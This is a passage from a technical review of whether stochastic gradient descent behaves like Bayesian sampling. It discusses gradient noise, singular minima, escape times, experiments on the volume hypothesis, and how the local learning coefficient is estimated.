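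Franzese and colleagues propose adding noise only where the batch noise falls short, so that the total is equal within each layer. This limits the learning rate, because the method can only add noise. In the example, the learning rate could be at most 0.002. At that rate, the steep direction would have exactly the right amount of noise, and the flat one would need more.

Mandt and colleagues checked their prediction by running SGD on a linear regression of wine quality, and the measured covariance matched it closely. They don't expect their assumptions to hold early in training, when the parameters are still far from a minimum. For neural networks, the main obstacle is the assumption that the loss is a quadratic bowl, since neural networks are singular models and have directions with no curvature.

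Some predictions depend only on the overall strength of the noise. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, summarize it as ηn/S, the learning rate times the number of examples divided by the batch size. They reasoned that too little noise leaves SGD in sharp minima and too much keeps it from fitting the data, so the best batch size should grow in proportion to the learning rate. The best batch size did so across two orders of magnitude in a network with 800 hidden units trained on 1,000 images of digits. This supports the idea that noise affects which minimum SGD finds, but it provides little evidence about whether SGD selects minima according to a posterior.

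### Drift along a valley of minima

When a network has more parameters than it needs, its minima often form connected valleys. Noise can then move the parameters along the valley floor, even though the loss there is constant and its gradient is zero. For example, in the loss ½h(x)y², every point with y = 0 is a minimum, and h(x) is the curvature of the valley walls at position x. The gradient in the x direction is ½h′(x)y², so whenever noise moves y away from zero, in either direction, gradient descent moves x toward places where the valley is wider. These steps are tiny, but they accumulate because they all go the same way.

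How far the drift goes depends on the noise. Suppose the learner minimizes squared error and someone adds a new random error of ±δ to the label at every step. The gradient noise then has covariance δ² times the Hessian, the matrix of curvatures. There is no noise along the valley, and the variance of y is ηδ²/2 at every x. On average, x moves by −η²δ²h′(x)/4 per step, so it drifts toward smaller h and stops only where h stops decreasing.

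Isotropic noise also pushes x toward wider places, but it moves x randomly along the valley too. The two effects balance at a distribution proportional to 1/√h, which is the posterior's weight at each point of the valley. If h varies between 1 and 4, the posterior is only twice as dense at the widest point as at the narrowest. SGD with label noise would instead move x all the way to the widest point, provided no narrower stretch lay between.

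Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, proved a general version of this result for any noise covariance. As the learning rate η goes to zero, the path of SGD over a number of steps proportional to 1/η² converges to a particular random process on the set of minima. An earlier analysis covered only about η^(−1.6) steps, over which the total movement vanishes in the limit. Since 1/η² is 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and 100 million at 0.0001, the drift can be too slow to matter in a short run with a small learning rate.

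With several directions across the valley, label noise and isotropic noise can favour different minima. Label noise favours a low sum of curvatures, while isotropic noise favours a low product. Suppose one point has curvatures 1 and 16 and another has 5 and 5. The products are 16 and 25, so the posterior is 25% denser at the first point. The sums are 17 and 10, so label noise favours the second. SGD with label noise therefore favours a different solution from the posterior, which is more than a matter of sampling the right posterior too narrowly or too widely.

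The preference can help generalization. Li and colleagues consider a linear problem in which only κ of the d input features matter and the learner represents each coefficient as a difference of two squares. They prove that SGD with label noise finds the right answer from almost any starting point, using a number of examples proportional to κ log d. Plain gradient descent from very large initial weights needs a number of examples proportional to d. With 10,000 features and 1,000 examples, its expected error is at least 90% of what it would be if it had learned nothing.

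The theorem requires the minima to form a smooth surface on which the number of curved directions is the same everywhere. The loss a²b² violates this condition because its two lines of minima cross at a point with no curvature in any direction. The theorem therefore excludes the points where singular learning theory predicts the most interesting behaviour. The noise must also persist at the minimum. If a network fits every example exactly under squared error, each example's gradient is zero and SGD stops unless something like label noise keeps it moving. A language model never fits every example exactly, because text can't be predicted perfectly.

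Symmetries lead to a similar conclusion. If a network's output depends on two weights only through their product, doubling one and halving the other leaves the output unchanged. A posterior spreads over all such pairs, weighted by the prior and by the width of the valley of low loss. Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove that, for a broad class of such symmetries, gradient noise instead moves the parameters systematically toward a single point, which does not depend on where training started and at which the noise from different directions balances.

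### What happens at singular minima

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, tests real batch noise on losses simple enough to plot. Its model multiplies the input by a polynomial Q(w), the labels are pure noise, and the loss is Q(w)² apart from a constant. In one experiment the loss is (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁². Every point on the line w₁ = 0 is a minimum, and the origin is the most singular. Batch noise moves the parameters off the line, the gradient then pushes w₂ toward zero, and the parameters zigzag slowly toward the origin. This drift agrees qualitatively with the posterior, but the distribution of SGD's parameters still differed from the posterior after 5,000 steps.

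Replacing the last factor with w₁⁴ changes the outcome, because the gradient of Q is then zero along the whole line. The batch noise is proportional to that gradient, so it vanishes too. A thousand SGD runs that started on the line stayed where they were, while the posterior gradually concentrated at the origin. The contrast is a little weaker because the posterior also takes a long time to concentrate. The origin and the rest of the line have the same learning coefficient, 1/4, and the posterior favors the origin only because its multiplicity is 2 instead of 1.

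Langevin noise never vanishes, even where the loss is zero, and Larsson worked out how it should move the parameters there. For example, the loss a⁴b² is zero along both axes. Moving off the a-axis, where b = 0, the loss grows like b², and the learning coefficient is 1/2. Moving off the b-axis, it grows like a⁴, and the coefficient is 1/4. If the process starts on the a-axis, the noise makes b jitter quickly around zero, which on average pulls a toward the origin with strength 2/a in Larsson's units. The process reaches the origin, crosses onto the b-axis, and stays on that axis. For a²b², the pull is 1/a, and the process stops at the origin.

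For the loss on which SGD got stuck, the same calculation gives a pull of 1/w₂ toward the origin. Isotropic noise therefore moves the weights to the most singular point of this loss, while batch noise does not.

Larsson generalizes the example by dividing the set of minima into strata, each containing points with the same learning coefficient and multiplicity. He studies the Dirichlet form, an energy-like expression that determines how a diffusion moves, and proves that as the noise becomes small relative to the gradient, the rescaled form converges to a separate form on each stratum. These limits describe a process that moves within its stratum until it meets a more singular stratum, then continues there. This gives a candidate for the limiting motion, but Larsson does not prove that Langevin dynamics converges to it, and he leaves open how to join the motions on different strata into one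 process.

The theorem also assumes isotropic noise and an analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks. It applies to the loss on a fixed training set, whereas the free energy formula uses the singularities of the population loss. Larsson notes that his methods do not immediately cover noise whose covariance equals the Hessian. He considers this case of particular interest, and it is the kind of noise that matters most for SGD. The result that the process stops at the crossing also holds only in the limit. For the loss a²b² with noise of a realistic size, much of the posterior's weight lies away from the crossing, so the process would have to keep leaving it.

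### How long a run stays in a singular well

The motion so far has been along connected sets of minima. A run can also jump from one set to another if the noise carries it over the barrier between them. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, calculated how long this takes on average under Langevin dynamics:

mean time ≈ C T^(λ−d/2) (log 1/T)^(m−1) e^(h/T)

Here d is the number of parameters, h is the height of the barrier, λ and m are the learning coefficient and multiplicity of the well where the run starts, and C is a constant with an explicit expression. The formula becomes exact as the temperature T goes to zero. The mean time equals the total weight of the well divided by the rate at which probability can flow through the pass, and that weight is proportional to T^λ, up to logarithmic factors. So if everything else is equal, a smaller learning coefficient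 means a longer stay.

In one of Wang and Zhu's examples, a two-dimensional well is a circle of minima whose walls lose their curvature at one point. It has λ = 1/2 and m = 2, while an ordinary bowl has λ = 1 and m = 1. At a temperature of 0.001, this difference makes the mean escape time from the circle about 220 times longer than from the bowl, apart from constants. Halving the temperature raises this factor to about 340. But if the barrier height is 0.01, halving the temperature also multiplies the mean escape time from either well by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The singularity makes a noticeable difference when the barriers are equal, but a slightly higher barrier can outweigh it.

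Wang and Zhu ask how long a learned behaviour persists under continued training, a concern in AI safety. Their theorem assumes two separate sets of minima with equal loss, a single ordinary pass between them, an analytic loss, isotropic noise, and parameters that wrap around like angles. It gives only the mean time to jump between the two sets, so a developer cannot use it to work out how likely a jump is within a given amount of training. They say that applying the theorem to SGD would require controlling noise that depends on the parameters and showing that the continuous-time approximation stays accurate for as long as the jump takes.

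The barrier may not limit batch noise in the same way. In a one-dimensional experiment in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, nearly all runs that started near a sharp minimum moved to a degenerate one within 500 steps. Moving the two minima further apart raised the barrier but also made the sharp minimum sharper, and escape became easier. According to the post's formulas, escape began roughly where the learning rate times the curvature passed 2. At that point gradient descent overshoots a minimum and leaves even without noise, so step size may explain these escapes better than noise. When both minima were degenerate, no run escaped from the less singular one, although the posterior eventually shifts to the more singular one.

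### A tempered posterior for SGD itself

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to recover a posterior for SGD in singular models. They start from the observation that weights often subdiffuse late in training, meaning their distance from the starting point grows more slowly than the square root of time, the rate for ordinary diffusion. They model SGD like water seeping through porous ground, with the regions of low loss as the pores. In this model, the distance grows like t^(s/2λ), where λ is the local learning coefficient and s, the spectral dimension, measures how fast the process reaches new places.

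For a one-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories, the measured exponent was 0.33, so ten times as many steps moved the weights about twice as far. The exponent was 0.49 for a 33-million-parameter model, which is close to ordinary diffusion, and only 0.004 for an image classifier. A power law fitted all three well. This is good evidence for the power law but not for the role of λ, because Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculated s from the fitted slope and the measured λ, and any slope would have given some value of s.

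Hennick and De Baerdemacker then derive a steady state proportional to e^(−γL/D), where γ is a friction constant and D measures how fast the weights spread. Apart from the prior, this is a tempered posterior only within a region where D is roughly constant. They take D = ξ^(2−2λ/s), where λ is the learning coefficient and ξ is the length over which they average the fine detail of the landscape. Regions with different learning coefficients therefore have different temperatures, and SGD can favour some of them more than the posterior does. They suggest that this account explains why SGD and Bayesian sampling found similar functions in earlier experiments.

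To get a single number D, the proof takes the doubtful step of replacing the noise covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix. It justifies this by arguing that the difference becomes arbitrarily small for small learning rates and large batches, but so does all the noise. In the quadratic example, the noise remains ten times stronger in the steep direction at every learning rate and batch size, and that ratio gives SGD's distribution the wrong shape. The tempered posterior is therefore closer to a modelling assumption than to a consequence of how SGD works.

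The direct test used moons, a toy problem in which a network separates two interlocking crescents of points. Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained 500 copies of a network, each from a different random start, on 512 points. The network had two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared each cluster's share of the SGD solutions with its share of the posterior. Without correction, one cluster's share of the SGD solutions was too large. After they corrected for the predicted tempering, the KL divergence from the posterior was 0.009, about the same as between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57% of the time.

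The agreement is close, but the test was not very demanding. Hennick and De Baerdemacker used SGLD to approximate the posterior and started its runs from SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest learning coefficients, so the runs had little chance of finding parts of the posterior that SGD never reaches. They also chose the scale ξ by comparing the predicted distribution with the observed one. They describe diffusion as faster where the learning coefficient is small, which follows from the formula for D if ξ is greater than 1, but at the value they used, 0.5, diffusion is slower there.

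The theory also assumes that SGD reaches an approximate steady state. Hennick and De Baerdemacker acknowledge that label noise could keep the parameters moving indefinitely, and they show that even a small steady drift in an unbounded space would rule out a stationary distribution. The theory does not cover Adam either. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the distance the weights travelled correlated strongly with the learning coefficient under SGD but not under Adam. They suggest that Adam's rescaling changes the geometry in which one should measure volume, so the usual learning coefficient may be the wrong measure. Li and colleagues also leave Adam and momentum to future work, and the large language models described earlier were trained with AdamW or Muon.

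## Do gradient descent and random sampling pick the same solutions?

Gradient descent and a posterior could favour the same functions even though SGD's noise does not make it a posterior sampler. Researchers have tested this by comparing trained networks with random ones. They draw weights from a distribution like the one used to initialise networks and keep only the draws that classify every training example correctly. These networks are a sample from a posterior whose likelihood is the same for every network that fits the training labels perfectly and zero for all others.

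### Two learners compared function by function

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, asked how often each learner produces each function. They identified a function by the labels it gives to a fixed test set, usually 100 images, rather than by the network's weights, because no two runs end at the same weights. In the main experiment, the network classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, as even or odd, so each function was a string of 100 zeros and ones. About 10³⁰ such strings exist, and a large network can produce any of them while classifying all 10,000 training images correctly.

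To estimate the probabilities under SGD, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units from a million random starts and counted how often each function appeared. Each run stopped after the first pass over the data that ended with no training errors.

Drawing random weights until a network classifies 10,000 images correctly would take far too long, so Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process for the Bayesian side of the comparison. The outputs of an infinitely wide network with random weights follow a joint Gaussian distribution on any set of images, and this distribution can be calculated from the architecture. They treated the training labels as target outputs of −1 and +1, conditioned the Gaussian on them, drew outputs for the 100 test images, and took their signs. For networks trained with log loss, they needed a further approximation, expectation propagation,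 to calculate the probability of each function that training had found.

With squared error, the two learners agreed closely. The samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process draws. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the total for each learner. The two learners' probabilities for these functions typically agreed to within a factor of ten, while the average probability over all possible functions is about 10⁻³⁰. Mingard and colleagues also found correlations for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, a recurrent network on film reviews, and several relatives of SGD, including Adam. The match was looser with log loss, possibly because of the extra approximation.

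Part of this agreement arises because errors on different test images were almost independent, so a function's probability was roughly the product of 100 probabilities, one for each image. Two learners that tend to misclassify the same few images will therefore give most functions similar probabilities. Suppose that errors occur on only five images, and that one learner gets each of them wrong 30% of the time and the other 40%. The two learners' probabilities for each of the 32 possible functions then differ by at most a factor of about four, even though the second learner makes a third more errors on average. In the actual experiment, the average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

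The agreement also weakened when Mingard and colleagues randomized 20% of the training labels. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process draws but only 24.3% of the training runs. Training still found nearly all the functions that the posterior favoured, but most runs ended at functions that never appeared among the draws. Average test error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the Gaussian process.

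Mingard and colleagues explain this by comparing the volume of weights that compute a function, which determines the function's posterior probability, with the volume of starting points from which training reaches that function. If the first volume varies by many orders of magnitude between functions, the second will probably vary with it. Random labels reduce this variation, which leaves more room for other features of training to affect the result. More training data had the opposite effect, tightening the correlation as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

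The optimizer's settings affected the error even with clean labels. When Mingard and colleagues raised Adam's batch size from 32 to 512, the average error rose from 1.13% to 2.67%. Quadrupling the learning rate then lowered it to 2.14%. The posterior cannot account for these changes because it has no batch size or learning rate. The researchers call the changes second-order effects and argue that the prior over functions is the main reason large networks generalize at all.

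### Guess and check

The Gaussian process represents an infinitely wide network, so this experiment did not compare SGD with random draws of the network that SGD trained. Chiang and colleagues later made that comparison by drawing the weights of a finite network at random until a draw classified all the training examples correctly, a procedure they called guess and check. The resulting networks seemed to generalize about as well as trained ones. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, that networks generalize because solutions that generalize well occupy most of the parameter volume that fits the training data. On this view, the architecture is mostly responsible for generalization, and gradient descent is mainly a fast way to find a fit.

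Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and traced the apparent tie to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, a much wider range than usual. With this range and 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6%, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess and check did not change.

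The reason is that multiplying all the weights in a layer of such a ReLU network by ten makes its outputs ten times larger but leaves every predicted label the same. A randomly drawn network therefore classifies equally well at any scale. Scale does affect training, because the gradient of the log loss depends on the size of the outputs. If the correct class leads by 0.1, the gradient with respect to that lead is about 0.48, but if it leads by 10, the gradient is about 0.00005. SGD that starts with large weights almost stops once every label is right, even if the images still lie close to the boundary between the classes. With smaller weights, it keeps moving that boundary away from the images.

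Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted the training data perfectly, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. This is direct evidence that SGD moves toward solutions that are unusual among those that fit.

Chiang and colleagues also argued that wider networks contain a larger share of good solutions. They found that wider random networks did better than narrower ones at the same loss, after dividing the outputs by the product of the sizes of the weight matrices to remove the effect of scale. Peleg and Hein divided instead by the steepest slope they measured between input and output, which relates the result to the distance between an image and the class boundary. With this correction, wider random networks did worse at the same loss. The average accuracy over all random networks, which needs no correction,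 barely changed with width. SGD's accuracy improved with width, so in these experiments the benefit of wider networks came from training.

Depth affected random and trained networks similarly. As Peleg and Hein added layers, the random networks became less accurate, and the trained ones either got worse or stayed about the same. They attribute this to the architecture but do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since their training sets were tiny. A coin-flipping classifier labels all 32 images in a set correctly about once in four billion tries. Random networks can do better, but the number of tries needed still grows exponentially with the number of images, and Peleg and Hein stopped at 32 training images for digits and 24 for colour photographs.

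### Estimating volume without guessing

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, estimated how much parameter volume belongs to each combination of training loss and test performance. They used molecular simulation methods from physics, which can measure volumes too small to find by random sampling. The logarithm of this volume is an entropy. At low training loss, the networks with the highest entropy generally matched or beat the test performance of those trained with SGD. An earlier study, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), found that the largest volumes had high test accuracy for a small network that separated points on spirals.

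These results contradict those of Peleg and Hein. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the size of the training set explained the difference. They studied networks whose weights can only be −1 or +1, so volume becomes a count of networks. They trained these networks on 30, 300 or 600 images from all ten classes. The smallest network has 75,958 weights. They used the Wang-Landau method to count how many settings of its weights give each test accuracy. Physicists developed this method to count the states of a system at each energy.

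A hundred coins illustrate the problem it solves. About 10²⁹ arrangements have exactly fifty heads, and only one has a hundred. Flipping coins at random will almost certainly never produce a hundred heads. But suppose each proposed flip is less likely to be accepted when more arrangements have the resulting number of heads. With the right probabilities, the process visits every number of heads equally often, including zero and a hundred.

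Choosing those probabilities requires the counts, which are what one wants to know. The Wang-Landau method therefore starts by assuming that all the counts are equal and corrects them as it goes. For networks, let g(A, Q) be the current estimate of how many have training score A and test accuracy Q. Each step flips a few weights, typically three to nine here, and computes the new scores A′ and Q′. The method accepts the change with probability

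min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′))

It then multiplies the estimate for the current pair of scores by a factor f, which makes another visit less likely. If a pair's estimate is too low, the process visits that pair too often, and each visit raises the estimate. Once the process has visited all pairs about equally often, it replaces f with its square root and restarts the count of visits. The factor starts at e, about 2.7, and the final rounds make only tiny corrections.

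Pakman and colleagues ran four or six such searches in parallel over overlapping ranges of test accuracy and let them exchange networks. The searches covered only networks that made at most five mistakes on the training set and had a test accuracy within a ten-point range around the most common value. Even so, the longest run took almost four weeks. Among networks with perfect training scores, the number of networks falls so steeply on either side of the most common test accuracy that a randomly drawn network would almost certainly score close to it. Pakman and colleagues therefore used that accuracy as the result of random sampling.

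For comparison, they trained the same networks with a method that keeps real-valued weights in the background and uses only their signs to make predictions. They used Adam, either on the full training set at every step or on small batches. The table shows by how many percentage points training beat random sampling on new images. Fashion-MNIST is a similar collection with pictures of clothing.

| Data and network | Full batch: 30 examples | 300 | 600 | Small batches: 30 examples | 300 | 600 |
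|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

The advantage of training over random sampling shrank a great deal between 30 and 300 examples. The change from 300 to 600 is less clear. The gap grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points for the deeper network on MNIST with full-batch training, and it grew slightly in three of the six cases with small-batch training. Accuracy varied by several points between training runs, so these increases may be due to chance, as may any decreases over this range.

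With 600 examples, full-batch training was still 5.4 to 13.5 points more accurate than random sampling. Full-batch training uses the exact gradient, so this advantage cannot come from batch noise. In all six cases, random sampling with 600 examples was also less accurate than either kind of training with 300.

A gap in percentage points can shrink just because both learners improve. With 30 training examples, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training for the base network on MNIST, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. The ratio also rose for the other two networks on MNIST, but it fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST, from 1.7 to 1.4 for the base network. So whether random sampling gets closer to full-batch training with more examples depends on the data set and on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio.

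Pakman and colleagues take from earlier work a theoretical argument that random sampling should improve with more data. Suppose a random network computes the correct function with probability p. A network with an error rate above ε classifies all n training examples correctly with probability at most e^(−εn). Averaged over training sets, such networks therefore make up at most e^(−εn)/p of those that fit the data. If p is 10⁻³⁰, on average no more than about 5% of the networks that fit 600 examples can have an error rate above 12%. With 30 examples, the bound exceeds 1 and rules out nothing. The argument depends on the correct function being fairly common among random networks, as simple functions tend to be. Pakman and colleagues therefore regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of this bias toward simple functions, not as a separate explanation.

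The argument shows why random sampling can work, but not that it will match gradient descent at any particular sample size. Factors other than sample size could also explain the conflicting results. Pakman and colleagues' networks had binary weights, so the trend they found may not hold for ordinary networks. Yang and colleagues found that high-entropy networks had a larger advantage when the networks were narrower, and in one task the advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough. Width may therefore explain part of the disagreement, although Pakman and colleagues found that doubling a layer's width improved random sampling by about one or two points in five of six cases.

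### Why width can hurt random sampling and depth can help

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that a network's shape can affect whether gradient descent and random sampling pick the same solutions. They studied matrix factorization, in which a learner must reconstruct a hidden matrix from fewer measurements than the matrix has entries. This is possible because the hidden matrix has low rank, so its entries are related to one another. The learner represents its reconstruction as a product of matrices, possibly with a nonlinear function applied between them. The number of matrices is the depth, and their inner dimension is the width.

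If a 2 × 2 matrix of rank 1 has 1, 2 as its first row and its second row starts with 3, the last entry must be 6. A learner biased toward low rank can therefore fill in that entry from the other three.

Random sampling loses this preference as the width grows. In a product of two random matrices, each entry is a sum of as many random terms as the width. As the number of terms grows, the entries become independent Gaussian variables, and knowing three of them no longer helps predict the fourth. Alexander and colleagues prove that, in the limit of infinite width, random networks that fit the measurements do no better on the rest of the matrix than random networks that ignore them. For Gaussian weights, the remaining difference shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. An existing theorem guarantees that gradient descent from small starting weights succeeds at depth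 two without a nonlinearity, so gradient descent is provably better than random sampling in that case.

Increasing depth, unlike increasing width, helps random sampling generalize. When many random matrices are multiplied together, one direction grows much faster than the others, so the product is close to rank 1. Alexander and colleagues prove that if the hidden matrix has rank 1, the probability that a random fit generalizes badly falls at least as fast as one over the depth. In their experiments on 5 × 5 matrices with 15 measurements, random sampling performed worse as width increased and closer to gradient descent as depth increased.

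The theorem on depth assumes no nonlinearity, suitable measurements, and weights rescaled so that the product keeps a fixed size. It also assumes that the hidden matrix has rank 1, which the learner strongly prefers. That preference could be harmful if the matrix had rank 3. The theorem on width covers nonlinear functions such as tanh but not ReLU, and it keeps the allowed training loss fixed as the width grows. Alexander and colleagues point out that random sampling might still work if the allowed loss were small enough at each width.

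Infinite width made random sampling useless here, but Mingard and colleagues' Gaussian process, which is also infinitely wide, classified digits very well because its inputs overlap. Each column of the hidden matrix corresponds to a network's response to an input with a single 1 in that column's position, so no two of these inputs overlap. Two pictures of a seven, by contrast, share many pixels, so even an infinitely wide random network tends to give them similar outputs, and a label for one carries information about the other.

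### The volume around a trained network

None of these methods can count the solutions of a language model. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates only the probability that randomly drawn starting weights would land in a region around one trained network where the predictions are nearly the same. "Nearly the same" here means an average KL divergence of less than 0.01 from the trained network's predictions. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimate is about one in 10 to the power of 360 million.

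Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume of the region around the trained weights where the predictions stay nearly the same. They move away from the weights in random directions and record how far they can go before the predictions change too much. This is difficult with millions of parameters, because a region that is long in a few directions and short in most can have a large volume, but a random direction almost always reaches its edge quickly. They say the basic method probably underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. To improve the estimate, they use Adam's running averages to identify flatter directions, sample those directions more often, and correct for the uneven sampling.

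The estimate may still be far too low. It amounts to about twelve decimal digits for each parameter, while a 32-bit number holds fewer than ten. Some of the excess could come from trained weights far outside the typical range of starting weights. Scherlis and Belrose say they do not know how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

Comparisons between networks are more informative. The estimated volume around Pythia 31M shrank during training, as expected if the network was learning more detailed behaviour. Scherlis and Belrose also trained image classifiers with an extra loss term that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. These "poisoned" networks fitted the ordinary training data but generalized worse, and they ended with smaller volumes than normal networks, although their volumes had been larger earlier in training.

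This supports a link between volume and generalization, but it does not show that gradient descent selects solutions by volume. The poisoned networks generalized poorly because Scherlis and Belrose changed the loss, so the experiment did not test which kind of network training tends to produce under the same conditions. They think training probably does not sample exactly from the posterior. They find it more plausible that a region's total volume determines how often training ends there, while the optimizer determines where in the region it stops. Testing this would require measuring the volume of starting points that lead to each outcome, which they suggest as future work.

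### What agreement between the two learners can support

The evidence that gradient descent favors the same functions as the posterior is strongest when functions occupy vastly different volumes of parameter space. In the experiment with clean digits, a few tens of functions out of 10³⁰ held most of the posterior probability, and training found the same ones. A tenfold error in the probabilities hardly matters on that scale. The posterior is therefore a reasonable explanation of why a large network generalizes even though most functions that fit its training data would not.

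Random sampling is a poor guide to differences of a few percentage points in SGD's accuracy, and sometimes to larger ones. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, the scale of the starting weights changed SGD's accuracy by almost 13 points but did not affect the random networks, so no property of the posterior they were sampled from can explain the change.

In the earlier example, the posterior moved from the simpler region A to the more accurate region B near 48,600 examples. If training favoured A ten times more than the posterior does, the switch would come only about 250 examples later. But if no downhill path led out of A, training could stay there however many examples were added. Mingard and colleagues' experiments do not show which case is more common in practice, because they compare independent runs on a fixed training set rather than following a network as data accumulate.

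The definition of a function also limits what alignment researchers can learn from the correlation. Two networks count as the same function if they give the same labels to 100 images from the training distribution, even if their internal mechanisms differ. A million runs provide almost no evidence about functions that appear less than once in a million runs. Because many parameter settings can produce the same function, SGD and the posterior could give every function the same probability but favor settings with different local learning coefficients.

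## What does a learning coefficient estimated on a trained network measure?

Nobody can calculate the local learning coefficient (LLC) of a large nonlinear network, so researchers estimate it by adding noise to the trained weights and recording how much the loss rises. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method, which works well in networks simple enough to have known coefficients. In other networks, the result depends on the sampler's settings and may reflect ordinary curvature as well as singularities.

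### The estimator

The method uses a link between volume and average loss to estimate the learning coefficient λ. Suppose the volume of parameter settings with excess loss at most ε grows like ε^λ. A tempered posterior with n examples and inverse temperature β multiplies the weight of a setting with excess loss ε by e^(−nβε). The excess loss then has a density proportional to ε^(λ−1)e^(−nβε), with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying this mean by nβ, the effective sample size, recovers λ. For the losses w² and w⁴, this gives 1/2 and 1/4 at any temperature.

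To study the neighbourhood of one trained network w*, Lau and colleagues add a quadratic pull toward it:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

Here L_n is the training loss and γ is the localization strength. They start SGLD at w* and repeat the update

w ← w − (s/2)[nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √s ξ

where s is the step size, L_B is the loss on a random batch, and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise. They discard the early steps, average the loss over the rest, and calculate

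λ̂ = nβ(average loss − L_n(w*))

Watanabe proved that such an estimate is unbiased in the limit of large n if β = 1/log n, sampling is exact, and the conditions of his theory hold. For a million examples, this makes nβ about 72,000, so an average loss 0.01 above the starting loss gives an estimate of about 720. Chen and Murfet note that the theorem also allows any fixed multiple of 1/log n, and that researchers often choose other temperatures because SGLD behaves better at them.

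Each setting can distort the result:

| Setting | If too small | If too large |
|---|---|---|
| Step size s | The chain has not spread out, and the estimate is too low | Numerical errors raise the estimate or make the chain diverge |
| Effective sample size nβ | The chain sees only coarse features of the loss | Any remaining slope at w* has a large effect |
| Localization γ | The chain can wander to a region of lower loss | The pull overwhelms the gradient of the loss |
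| Chain length | The loss is still rising, and the estimate is too low | The run wastes computing time and may wander away |

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. They recommend checking it with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which rejects some proposed steps to correct numerical errors. At a good step size, MALA would accept 90 to 95% of the steps. They also recommend lengthening the chain until the loss levels off, and in their main experiments they discarded the first 90% of each run.

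The localization strength γ should set the size of the neighbourhood, but in a short run the chain length can matter more. With γ = 1, the localizing pull would let a weight in a flat direction spread to a standard deviation of 1. Lau and colleagues' runs on ResNet18, an image classifier, used 3,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁷, and over that many steps the noise spreads each weight by only about 0.024. In theory, every direction with ordinary quadratic curvature adds 1/2 to λ, however small the curvature. With 50,000 training images, nβ is about 4,600, and a direction in these runs would add at least half of that 1/2 only if its curvature exceeded about 0.25, ignoring batch noise. If only the pull limited the spread, the cutoff would be near 0.0002.

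### Checks against known values

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in a row, with no nonlinearity between them. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the network's loss is singular because many sets of matrices have the same product. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for the network's learning coefficient, so researchers can compare their estimates with the true value.

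Lau and colleagues tested 545 randomly generated networks with between about a thousand and 100 million parameters. When they started the sampler at weights that computed the target function exactly, the estimated learning coefficients closely followed the true values across this range. The estimates were also accurate when the sampler started from weights found by 50,000 steps of SGD.

The test at trained weights was fairly mild because the labels had almost no noise, so a minimum of the training loss was also a minimum of the population loss, the average loss over the whole data distribution. With noisy labels, the two minima differ, but the effect on the estimate can be small. In a bowl-shaped log loss, the estimate is correct at the training minimum and, on average, too low by a fraction of 1/log n at the population minimum, where n is the number of examples. This fraction is 7% for a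 million examples.

Lau and colleagues also knew the correct answers when they worked out how to choose the estimator's settings, and they tuned those settings separately for each range of network sizes. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among all the optimal parameters, while they measured the coefficient at a randomly chosen one, where the true local value could be higher.

Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, compared SGLD, which uses mini-batches, with MALA, which uses the full data set at every step, on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. The two methods gave nearly identical estimates on 100 to 100,000 examples, so using mini-batches made little difference. Both methods used the same starting weights, step size and temperature, so their agreement does not show that either estimate was correct.

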